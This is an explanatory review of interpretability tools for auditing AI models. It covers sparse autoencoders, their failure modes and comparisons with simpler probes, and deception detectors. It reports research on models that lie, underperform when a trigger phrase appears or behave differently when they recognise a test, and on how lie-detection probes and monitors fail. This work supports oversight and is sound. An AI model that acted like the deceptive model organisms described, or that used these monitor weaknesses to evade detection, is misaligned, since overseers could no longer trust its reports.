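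To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second, much smaller SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The smaller SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. They also gave GPT-4o mini descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents the parts came from. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the smaller SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions, so the Einstein latent may contain something that the list of parts leaves out.

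Leask and colleagues studied two small models and did not test very large SAEs. They advise researchers to try several sizes and use the one that suits the task. This is sensible advice for exploring a model, but an auditor who follows it may be tempted to keep changing the size until a convenient latent appears, and should therefore report every size tried.

### Latents that silently miss cases

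As dictionaries grow, a broad latent often splits into narrower ones, such as "math" into "algebra" and "geometry". This feature splitting is a nuisance, but an auditor can see it because the narrower latents have sensible labels. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes feature absorption, which is much harder to notice. A general latent stays inactive on some cases it should cover because a more specific latent activates instead.

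Their main example comes from a published SAE with 16,000 latents, trained on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, is 0.81 out of 1. In a sample prompt, it was active on every word starting with S except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to "short" in its various spellings, was active on that word instead.

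Latent 1085 had absorbed part of the "starts with S" direction. It was only about a fifth as aligned with that direction as latent 6510, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount. The researchers removed latents one at a time and measured how strongly the model still favoured S as the first letter of "short". Removing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect.

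This happens for the same reason as in the blue square example. The word "short" always starts with S, so training favors one latent that covers both facts over two separate ones. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data. A general feature was present in 25% of cases, and a specific feature was present in 5%, always together with the general one. The general feature's latent stayed inactive whenever the specific feature was present, so it missed a fifth of the cases it should have detected.

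"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the SAEs' size or sparsity did not eliminate it. An auditor might therefore have a latent labelled "deception" that works on all the examples used to label it but is inactive on lies about money, because a latent for financial statements activates on them instead. Absorption could also spoil a steering experiment, because suppressing a general "this is a test" latent would leave the more specific ones active.

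An auditor can look for absorption by training a linear probe on examples labelled for the property and checking where the probe detects the property but the latent is inactive. However, an auditor with enough labels to do this could use the probe instead of the latent.

### The sparsity budget

The number of latents an SAE may use per token also affects the errors it makes. Chanin and colleagues found that when SAEs used few latents per token, the latents for a word's first letter tended to raise few false alarms but miss many words. With more latents per token, they tended to miss fewer words but raise more false alarms.

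Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* that allowing more active latents can also make latents less sensitive. They measured sensitivity as how often a latent that is active on a text stays active when someone rewrites the text with the same meaning. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps the two highest-scoring latents, and the scores for code, law and French are 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0, so the law latent is active. If a paraphrase raises the French score to 3.2, the law latent becomes inactive, although the text is as much about law as before.

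Huang and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of k, using three seeds for each combination. For rare latents, the chance of staying active fell from 64.5% at k = 32 to 59.1% at k = 64 and 49.7% at k = 128. Dictionary size made almost no difference. In the largest dictionary, the reconstruction error fell by about a third as k rose from 32 to 128. Choosing the SAE with the best reconstruction would therefore have given an auditor the least stable rare latents.

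A higher k includes weaker latents, whose scores are close together. At k = 128, the weakest latent included and the strongest one excluded were nearly tied on 54% of texts, up from 10% at k = 32. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out after a paraphrase 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

Some of these changes may be harmless, since a latent that tracks a particular word should become inactive when the word disappears. The SAEs were also small and trained on at most 10 million tokens. But "rare" here means active on 0.5% to 5% of activations. The researchers excluded rarer features because they had too few examples, so their figures do not cover the very rare features that an auditor may need most.

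Huang and colleagues partly fixed the problem with a training objective that keeps a text's active latents ranked above competing latents when the text is paraphrased. It raised the figure for rare latents by 8.8 percentage points on new texts, with little effect on reconstruction. Without retraining, an auditor can still paraphrase the transcripts under investigation and check whether the important latents stay active.

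### Comparisons with random baselines

A latent's convincing label may have little to do with what the SAE learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. They made each activation, a list of 100 numbers, by adding together about 20 features from a set of 3,200. They set each SAE design to the correct dictionary size and number of active latents.

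Some features were much more common than others, as in real text. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common ones.

When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. BatchTopK, which limits active features across a whole batch of tokens instead of for each token, recovered three of the 3,200. TopK had no comparable advantage on activations from a real model, so this result doesn't show an auditor that TopK solves the problem.

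For the tests on real models, Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs alongside versions in which they fixed part of the SAE at random values. If the usual scores measured whether an SAE had learned the model's features, the ordinary SAEs should have won easily. These are the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one latent | Causal editing |
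|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder directions kept close to random ones | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder directions fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Guessing would score 0.5 in the detection column. Causal editing tests whether swapping latents can change one fact without changing others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The accuracy of labels for the SAE with nearly random decoder directions was also within about 0.03 of the trained SAE's 0.90.

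Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their baselines' performance when they say that the baselines "match" trained SAEs. In 30 comparisons across different models, layers and designs, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance every time, and did significantly better at detection in 21 and at editing in 20.

The strongest baseline is also less random than it sounds. It kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, but such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature it has learned. That is high for a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions almost always have a similarity close to zero. The versions with fully fixed directions are a cleaner test, and the trained SAE clearly beat them at editing in this layer.

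Still, trained and random dictionaries have uncomfortably close detection scores. Korznikov and colleagues point out that, for almost any concept, a few of the tens of thousands of latents will match by chance. They criticize how researchers evaluate SAEs but do not conclude that SAEs are useless. An auditor who reports that a latent detects test recognition with 70% accuracy should also report the accuracy of the best latent in a random dictionary.

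Researchers can also randomise the model instead of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automated scores do not reliably separate the two kinds of model. A model with random weights still produces similar activations each time it reads the same word, so a latent can track that word and get a good label even though the model has learned nothing. A good label score therefore partly reflects the text the model reads.

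### Whether the benchmarks can be trusted

Researchers usually choose between SAE designs with SAEBench, a standard set of tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked whether six SAEBench measures gave the same score when rerun on the same SAE, agreed with the true quality of SAEs trained on artificial data, and could distinguish between SAEs as training went on.

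Two measures, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) and Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), failed badly. TPP removes the latents most important for one category, such as a profession, and checks whether a probe for that category loses more accuracy than probes for the others. SCR starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, and checks whether removing the latents for gender removes the bias.

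With 50 latents removed, the average score on targeted probe perturbation (TPP) was 0.094, but the scores of two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would have to differ by 0.083 for one run of each to reliably tell them apart. With ten removed, TPP scores had essentially no correlation with true quality. On spurious correlation removal (SCR), a perfect SAE, built from the correct answers, scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 latents removed, better SAEs tended to get lower SCR scores, and both measures fell as training progressed. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both measures.

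The most reliable measure was a version of the detection test called sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of five. Its scores varied by only 0.2% between reruns. But SAEs of similar design were hard to separate even with sae-probes. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores could be used to distinguish the variants with confidence, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. On many of the others, a different variant scored best with each seed.

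Noise in the detection test affects how to read the random baselines. Chanin estimates that on the original test with one latent, a gap between single runs must be about 0.035 to be reliable. The trained SAE in the table beats the one with fixed random decoder directions by 0.029. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three seeds, which reduces the noise, but some of their near-ties could still come from the test rather than from equally good SAEs.

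Chanin thinks better benchmarks are possible, mainly by using more datasets and more careful probing. An auditor can also partly avoid the problem, because an audit finding usually depends on a few latents that the auditor can test directly, whereas these benchmarks rank whole dictionaries.

### Several circuits for the same behaviour

More than one explanation of a network's circuits can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could each match the network's internal causes and effects.

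A made-up network shows how this can happen. Its job is to output "yes" when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is on. It has four neurons, each of which equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise:

- n₁: a is on and b is off
- n₂: b is on and a is off
- n₃: at least one is on
- n₄: both are on

The network outputs "yes" if 0.5·(n₁ + n₂) + 0.5·(n₃ − n₄) is above 0.25. The total is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. Removing n₃ and n₄ lowers the total for one input to 0.5, so every answer is still correct. Removing n₁ and n₂ instead has the same effect. An investigator who found n₁ and n₂ could therefore report that the network detects each case separately, while one who found n₃ and n₄ could report that it checks for "at least one" and rules out "both". The two circuits share no neurons, but each reproduces all of the network's answers.

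Both investigators in this example have found a real circuit, but neither circuit is the whole explanation. An auditor who disabled only n₁ and n₂ to stop the behaviour would see no change in the answers. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria. Here, testing each circuit alone and also removing each in turn would expose the problem. Nobody can list every candidate circuit in a frontier model, so it is unclear how often large models have rival explanations of this kind. An auditor who only wants to know whether a model will answer correctly may not need to choose between these explanations. The choice matters more for predicting what the model will do after a change.

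### What two auditors would have to agree on beforehand

Two auditors who use the same SAE should find the same latents, but their agreement shows only that both followed the instructions. To check the finding itself, at least one of them needs an SAE trained separately from a different seed. A protocol could require a shared SAE with published weights, so that others can repeat the analysis exactly, and a fixed number of independently trained SAEs, to test whether the result holds across seeds.

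The protocol would also have to fix the model version, the layers, the texts, the SAE design, the dictionary size and the number of active latents before anyone looks at results. Otherwise an auditor could try many combinations and get a positive result by chance. Three dictionary sizes, three sparsity levels, four designs and five layers make 180 possible analyses. If each had a 5% chance of producing a false finding, an auditor who ran them all could expect nine false findings. An auditor can explore freely on one set of transcripts and then test a single, fully specified claim on another.

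Auditors need a pass mark and a comparison for each kind of evidence. For a latent's label, they could set the share of labelled cases the latent may miss, how often it must stay active under paraphrase, and how far it must beat the best latent from a random dictionary. For steering, they need to set the dose and the number of random directions to try at that dose. For a circuit, they need to test the model with the circuit alone and with the circuit removed. If they expect to find nothing, they also have to decide how many seeds and dictionary sizes to search before stopping, since each new dictionary may contain latents that the others lack.

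Finally, they must decide what counts as the same finding. Suppose one auditor suppresses a latent for test recognition and the rate of covert actions rises from 10% to 20%. The other auditor's closest latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the first, but suppressing it raises the rate from 10% to 19%. The two latents don't match by Paulo and Belrose's standard, but the auditors agree if the claim is that the model behaves worse when it no longer recognises a test. A protocol should therefore state claims in terms of the model's behaviour where possible, and specify in advance how large a difference between the two auditors' results would count as disagreement.

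## Sparse autoencoders compared with simpler methods on practical tasks

Two auditors may agree on a finding from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) even though a simpler method would have given them the same answer. To show that an SAE is worth using, researchers have to compare it with the best simple method an auditor would otherwise use. An SAE can look useful when it isn't if researchers compare it only with a weaker method.

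*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared ordinary probes, which are classifiers that read a model's raw activations, with "SAE probes", which read an SAE's latents instead. When both kinds read only the last token of a text, the SAE probes did better 2.2% of the time. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text while the ordinary probes still read one token. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also combine information from several tokens.

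An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting misuse related to biology. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that its baseline was too weak because it took the highest value in each dimension of the raw activations across the text. That makes sense for latents, which are each supposed to mean something, but in raw activations it can hide a concept that is spread across several dimensions. If a concept lies along (1, −1) and a text has two tokens with activations (2, 0) and (0, 2), the first token gives a reading of 2, but the highest values, (2, 2), give a reading of 0.

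### Harmful requests under unseen jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of SAEs on a task developers care about, detecting prompts from users who want help with something harmful. They expected SAEs to do well. A linear probe can use any pattern in the activations, including those that separate the training examples only by chance. A probe limited to a few SAE latents has fewer such patterns available, so it should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

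They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, wording meant to get past a model's safeguards. Some of the harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that had not appeared in training.

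The ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes on a single SAE latent could not fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

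Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstruction left out relevant information. A linear probe fitted to the reconstruction scored lower than one fitted to the original activations, by 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

Smith and colleagues are not sure why the latents did so badly. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or it may be, and the SAE failed to learn those concepts. Accidental patterns may also have latents of their own, so using latents would not keep them out of the probe. An SAE could at best have tied with the linear probe on this test, because the linear probe was already so close to perfect.

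The team said this result alone would not have changed its plans, but other groups had reported similarly disappointing results, so it decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority, at least for a while. It planned to work instead on comparing models, on models trained to deceive, and on reasoning models. Smith and colleagues thought the field had somewhat over-invested in SAEs, but they expected to keep using them.

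### 113 tasks and four difficult settings

SAEs might do better on concepts other than harmful intent. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers imagined a practitioner who already has five standard methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks. For each task, the practitioner tries all five, keeps the one that does best on a validation set, and measures its AUC on separate test data. They then repeated this with SAE probes as an added option. If SAEs offer something the other methods lack, the average test score should rise.

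With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Having more methods to choose from can lower the score because a method sometimes scores highest on the validation set by luck.

Kantamneni and colleagues had not expected SAEs to help much under such easy conditions. With only ten examples and thousands of numbers per activation, many directions separate the examples perfectly and most of them fail on new text, so a restriction to meaningful latents ought to be more valuable. They therefore tried four harder settings:

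- Scarce data, with as few as two training examples
- Unbalanced data, in which between 5% and 95% of the examples were positive
- Wrong labels, with up to half of them flipped at random
- Shifted data, such as test prompts in another language, or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures

With scarce or unbalanced data, adding SAE probes made no meaningful difference on average. In the other two settings, validation performance is a poor predictor of test performance, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did worse on average in both settings.

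In one of the failures on shifted data, a latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French, because it was not active on the French phrase. An auditor who relied on the label would have had no warning of this.

SAE probes did better on some individual tasks, but a practitioner could not reliably tell which ones in advance. The study also compared eight SAE designs published up to December 2024. Performance improved slightly over time, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. These results don't show how well designs published since then would do.

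### Steering and detection in AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering as well as detection on two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models. For each layer studied, they took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE latents. A language model wrote texts containing each concept, and the methods that need labels got 144 training examples per concept.

In the steering test, the model answers an ordinary instruction while the method tries to work the concept into the answer. A language model then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

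score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with ratings of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the whole answer scores 0, so a method gets no credit for a fluent answer that never mentions the concept, or for gibberish that mentions it constantly. These are the averages across four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
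| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Much of the SAEs' poor detection score came from bad labels. When the researchers used the training examples to find the best latent for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels were often shallow. Still, a classifier that only counted words did about as well as the best latents, so these concepts were fairly easy to detect.

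Prompting was far ahead in steering, but this matters less for auditing, because AxBench tests changes that are easy to get by instructing a model trained to follow instructions. An auditor is more likely to want to suppress something, such as a model's recognition of a test, and telling the model that it is not in a test may not work. The difference in means is a fairer comparison for SAE latents, because both methods add a single direction to the activations. It scored 0.239, compared with 0.165 for the SAE latents. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than either, so the best direction for detecting a concept may be a poor one for changing it.

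### Better ways to choose a latent

Replies to AxBench mostly attribute the poor SAE results to the choice of latents. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) point out in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that researchers usually label a latent by the text that activates it, which need not match its effect on the output. One latent in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model was active on the word "primary", but turning it up made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 was not most active on words about hair, yet turning it up by the right amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

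They propose a quick check that needs no labelled data. The researcher amplifies a latent while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and sees whether the words the latent's direction should promote become likely. Dropping latents that failed the check raised the AxBench steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement over the 0.191 and 0.140 that AxBench reported for the same layers. But their scores were well above those figures even before they dropped any latents, so some of the improvement must come from other differences in set-up. Dropping latents also removes the hardest concepts from the average, while the other methods were scored on all 500. Prompting scored about 1.07 at both layers.

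Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels with tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They ran the posts through Gemma 2 9B, matched latents with the tags, and steered with the 50 best matches that passed Arad and colleagues' check. On several of the sites, these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench.

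Jørgensen and Hansen claim in their subtitle that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but they also call the paper a partial rebuttal, which is closer to what they found. Steering with latents still did worse than prompting. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts, and the Stack Exchange tags were probably easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. They also did not test the difference in means on the same tags, although anyone with tagged posts could compute it. Their better evidence is that the latents nearly matched prompting on the rating for including the concept, which suggests that the new labels describe what the latents do.

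Choosing which latents to steer, and how strongly, still takes trial and error. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best ones for steering it. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from an SAE's weights how strongly each latent needs to be steered. The rank correlations were at most about 0.55 in absolute value, so the predictions could help an auditor decide what to try first but would not replace the trials.

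### Concepts that nobody has named yet

All these tests start from a concept that somebody has already named. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are least useful in this case. Someone who wants to detect harmful intent can collect examples and fit a probe, and the SAE's reconstruction contains no information that the probe could not get from the original activation. But an auditor who wants to know how a new model differs from the old one does not yet know what to collect examples of. An SAE provides thousands of candidate concepts, which the auditor can rank by how much more often each is active on one model's answers than on the other's.

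Peng and colleagues add that errors do less damage when an SAE is used to suggest concepts. After a latent suggests a concept, the auditor can put the SAE aside, mark which texts contain the concept, and test the idea directly. This test will expose a misleading label or a latent that misses half its cases. It therefore addresses the worry about false leads well, but it doesn't help with concepts that no latent suggests, since the auditor never tests them.

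The negative studies themselves produced small discoveries of this kind. When Smith and colleagues looked at which latents best separated their harmful and harmless prompts, they found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed such differences before running the main test, so the linear probe's success on unfamiliar prompts is partly due to the SAE.

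Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing. A latent for punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. They then showed that an ordinary probe could also reveal the flaw. When they ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it scored highest on punctuation. An SAE can still split a difference into several parts that an auditor can examine separately, whereas a probe gives only one direction.

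In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) fed texts to a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded which of its SAE latents were active on each one. The texts could come from any model. By comparing answers to the same 1,000 prompts, they found that Grok 4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other frontier models. A language model that proposed differences by reading the answers cost two to eight times as much and tended to find smaller differences.

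They also searched 10,000 training examples for Tulu 3, an open model, for features of prompts that went with unexpected features of responses. Latents for mathematics and lists in the prompts often occurred with a latent for "hope" in the responses, because many answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The researchers then wrote new prompts and confirmed that Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase, even on some coding questions that had several parts and featured a character. The language model they used for comparison had not found the pattern.

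This is the clearest case here of an SAE finding something nobody was looking for and a later test confirming it. The comparison was with 2025 models, though, mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a stronger model might find more. The published labels also covered only 61,521 of the SAE's 65,536 latents. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because Goodfire, which trained the SAE, had removed many of the harmful features, which are probably the ones an auditor would most want.

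Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both kept using SAEs. Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team co-authored the study by Jiang and colleagues, and the company released its Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries nine months after deprioritizing SAE research. Anthropic searches worrying transcripts for latents worth investigating, which is much closer to the discovery that Peng and colleagues recommend than to the detection tasks on which SAEs did worse than simpler methods.

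### Searching without a target

If an auditor does not know what to look for, the negative results are mainly a reason to stop using the SAE once it has produced a lead. Suppose an auditor compares a model's answers in tests with its answers to real users, and sees from a latent that the model may cite company policy more often in tests. The auditor can have people label a few hundred answers by whether they cite company policy, check that the difference is real, and fit a linear probe to detect the behaviour from then on. To change the behaviour as well, the auditor can use the same labelled answers to compute a difference in means and steer with it.

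The detection failures also matter for discovery. A linear probe could detect harmful intent from Gemma's activations almost perfectly, but the SAE's latents did not isolate it nearly as well. An auditor browsing those latents without knowing to look for harmful intent could easily have missed it. The failure on French text suggests that an auditor could also find a latent for the right concept but underestimate how often the concept occurs. Like the differences between SAEs trained from different seeds, these failures mean that not finding a concept among the latents is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

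None of these studies tests whether a method can find something a model represents but never writes down, which may be what an auditor needs most. Jiang and colleagues' method needs only the audited model's text, so it works with black-box access but cannot reveal a model's suspicion that it is being tested if that suspicion leaves no trace in its answers. An SAE trained on the audited model's own activations might reveal it. Prompting and word counts cannot compete with an SAE on this task, and someone would have to think of the suspicion before training a linear probe to detect it.

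## How accurately probes detect deception and misuse

An auditor who knows what to look for, such as lies or requests for help with a cyberattack, can train a probe to detect it. Probes need little extra compute because they reuse activations the model has already computed. Their accuracy depends heavily on the training examples, and examples of misuse are much easier to label correctly than examples of deception.

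### Training and calibrating a deception probe

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published what later papers call the Apollo probe. They showed a model statements of scientific fact, each once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. They then used logistic regression to find a direction that separated the two sets of activations. Both sets contain the same statements, so the probe can separate them by the instruction but not by the statements' wording.

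Building a probe also requires choosing a layer, a way to combine token scores, and a threshold. The Apollo probe reads one layer and averages its score over the tokens of the model's reply. The threshold should be high enough that only 1% of ordinary, honest replies score above it. Recall is the share of lies that score above it.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) then tests the probe on lies that the model had not been told to tell. In one scenario, the model plays a trading bot that gets a tip it is not allowed to use. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, which gives the model a chance to lie.

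Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the honest replies, instead of from each reply's average score. When they corrected this, recall fell to 73.2%.

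Pooling tokens can set the threshold too low because long replies contribute most of the tokens. Suppose 95 honest replies have 1,000 tokens each, all scoring below 0.2, and five have ten tokens each, all scoring 0.6. The short replies supply only 50 of about 95,000 tokens, so more than 99% of tokens score below 0.2. A threshold of 0.2 would flag five of the 100 honest replies instead of the intended one.

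### What AUC and recall leave out

AUC summarises a probe's performance across all thresholds, but an auditor has to pick one, usually one that raises few false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents under pressure, reports an AUC of 0.979 for a probe that detects false statements. The probe caught 56.8% of deceptive runs at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%.

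Those false-positive rates are per turn, and an agent may take many turns to finish a task. At 2% per turn, an honest run of 30 turns has about a 45% chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms are independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) argues that researchers need to check what counts as one alarm and whether the threshold still works in new conditions before they present a probe's score as evidence of a working alarm.

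An average over several kinds of lie can also hide failure on one of them. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.94 for a lie detector on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model had been instructed to deceive in all but 271 of the 2,979 deceptive replies in the test set. On those 271, the AUC was 0.61 for one version of the detector and 0.54 for another, barely better than guessing. A detector that scored 0.98 on the instructed lies and 0.61 on the others would still average about 0.95. On the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the overall AUC was higher, at 0.98, but the detectors scored only 0.72 and 0.53 on uninstructed lies.

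### Lies that models learn in training

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues introduced in 2025, includes lies that models tell because of a prompt and lies they learned through fine-tuning. One of its fine-tuned models answers as if the user had a particular gender but denies knowing the user's gender. Another underperforms on reading questions when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. According to Cooney and colleagues, the Apollo probe and an older type of lie detector did little better than chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

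It is hard to tell whether the probes or the test cases were at fault. A model that has learned to deny knowing the user's gender may simply repeat a denial, without any belief that contradicts it. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 model organisms, which are models with a known hidden behaviour, and kept only the lies where the chain of thought showed the contradicting belief. They compared these with lies told under prompts:

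| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the model's activations as it answers a question about whether it just lied. The third detector uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, without access to its activations.

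The Apollo probe's AUC of 0.75 means it still tended to rank lies above honest replies, but a threshold set on ordinary chat no longer separated them. It also did poorly when the researchers used prompts to produce the lies about gender, so fine-tuning was not the only problem. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests fine-tuning caused that probe's decline.

A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained lies. The comparison favours this model because the researchers chose lies that were visible in the chain of thought. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors might contribute to an audit but cannot support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with probability of at least 95%".

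When a probe fails on a new kind of lie, the activations may contain no usable signal, or the probe may have learned the wrong direction. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) distinguishes these cases by training a new probe on half of the test set and scoring it on the other half. If the new probe works, the activations did contain a usable signal, and the original probe failed because of its training data.

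### Probes that detect instructions

A probe learns whatever best separates its two sets of examples, regardless of how the researchers label them. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that one type of probe detected whether the model was under instructions to deceive, not whether it had deceived anyone. Such a probe could still serve as a warning, but an auditor could not cite it as evidence that a particular answer was a lie.

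von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this by having models play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the easiest version, the false answers came from the character and the true ones from the ordinary assistant, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the character's prompt. They then put both answers after the character's prompt. In a separate test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction. If the model had to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, "(13)" was correct but disobedient, and "[11]" was wrong but obedient. These are the AUCs on Llama 3.3 70B:

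| Probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A score below 0.5 means the probe usually ranked the two answers in the wrong order. The DolusChat probe stayed accurate when both answers followed the same prompt, probably because its training data also paired honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt. The probe failed almost completely when truth and obedience conflicted.

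Von Klinski and colleagues count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model's ordinary assistant persona believes. One could object that a model playing a flat-earther is not lying when it says the Earth is flat, in which case some of the low scores in the second column are not errors. This objection doesn't apply to the arithmetic questions, which involve no character.

The new probe's training data included questions where the system prompt told the model to give the wrong answer, so its perfect score on the last test is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, because it had not trained on them. However, other misleading patterns may exist that nobody has tested for. On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

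### Why deception is hard to label

Nobody has a verified set of lies that a frontier model told for its own reasons. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes this as the main obstacle to progress. To label a reply as strategic deception, a researcher has to know what the model believed and whether it was trying to mislead someone.

Researchers often get models to deceive by putting them in a story. In one test, the model plays a secret service agent, and the US president asks it about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. The benchmark would count this as dishonest, although Gemini may not have been trying to fool anyone. The insider trading scenario has the same problem.

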